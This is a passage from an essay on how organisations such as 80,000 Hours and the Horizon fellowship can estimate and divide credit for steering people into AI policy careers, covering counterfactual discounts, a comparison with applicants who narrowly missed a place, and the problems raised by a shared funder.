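In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours described Cullen, a Harvard law student who had planned either to practise corporate law and donate the income or to work on environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy in 2017 and made some introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought this would probably not have happened otherwise. Michael Page gave up law after reading an 80,000 Hours article, worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and OpenAI, and then joined CSET. Page estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought the move to directly useful work forward by two years, so it could claim credit for at most two years of that work.

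The main text of the review gives no total for AI policy, but it explains how 80,000 Hours discounted its plan changes for the chance that people would have switched anyway or reached an equally good job later. The discount could be 20% or less for one career and 80% or more for another, so 80,000 Hours could take at least four times as much credit for one career as for another of equal value, depending on its judgement of what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours thought its examples were convincing as a group, but adding examples reduces only random error and would not correct the bias if people who were grateful for the advice tended to overrate it. An analyst at Open Philanthropy later concluded that the 2018 evaluation was too generous by a factor of about two.

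It is also hard to tell how much Horizon changed its fellows' careers. In 2026 it reported that over 90% of its alumni had taken full-time jobs in policy or government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors from when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, found that every fellow interviewed said it had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. Zwetsloot has said that Horizon picks people who are willing to live on government pay in the long run, so many of them might have entered government without it.

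Donors would learn more by comparing fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose Horizon takes 40 people and 36 are still in policy two years later, but so are 24 of the next 40 applicants on the list. The fellowship would then deserve credit for about 12 careers. It might deserve more credit for the work fellows do in the meantime, because a host doesn't pay the fellow's salary and so may gain an extra member of staff, whereas somebody else would have filled an ordinary vacancy.

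Dividing the credit among organisations is even harder, for the reason 80,000 Hours gave in its example of Sally. A graduate might hear Toner on the 80,000 Hours podcast, speak to an 80,000 Hours adviser, win a Horizon fellowship and then join CSET. Open Philanthropy has funded all three organisations. It might have a good case that its grants together influenced that person's career, but nobody could tell which grant was responsible.

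In 2018, 80,000 Hours hoped that, if it grew as planned, it could help build a network of more than a hundred people working on AI policy. Horizon alone now has more than a hundred fellows and alumni, but the published figures don't show how many of them 80,000 Hours advised, or how many had read its articles and would have applied anyway. Public interest in AI after ChatGPT must also have brought in people who had never heard of either organisation.

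The shared funding makes it harder to judge whether the advice was right, as well as whether it worked. When an adviser, a fellowship and a think tank all see the same need in Washington, they seem to have reached that view independently. If their main funder chose them partly because they shared its view, their agreement is weaker evidence that the view is correct. If it is mistaken, a hundred people could go to the wrong offices before anyone outside the network points it out.
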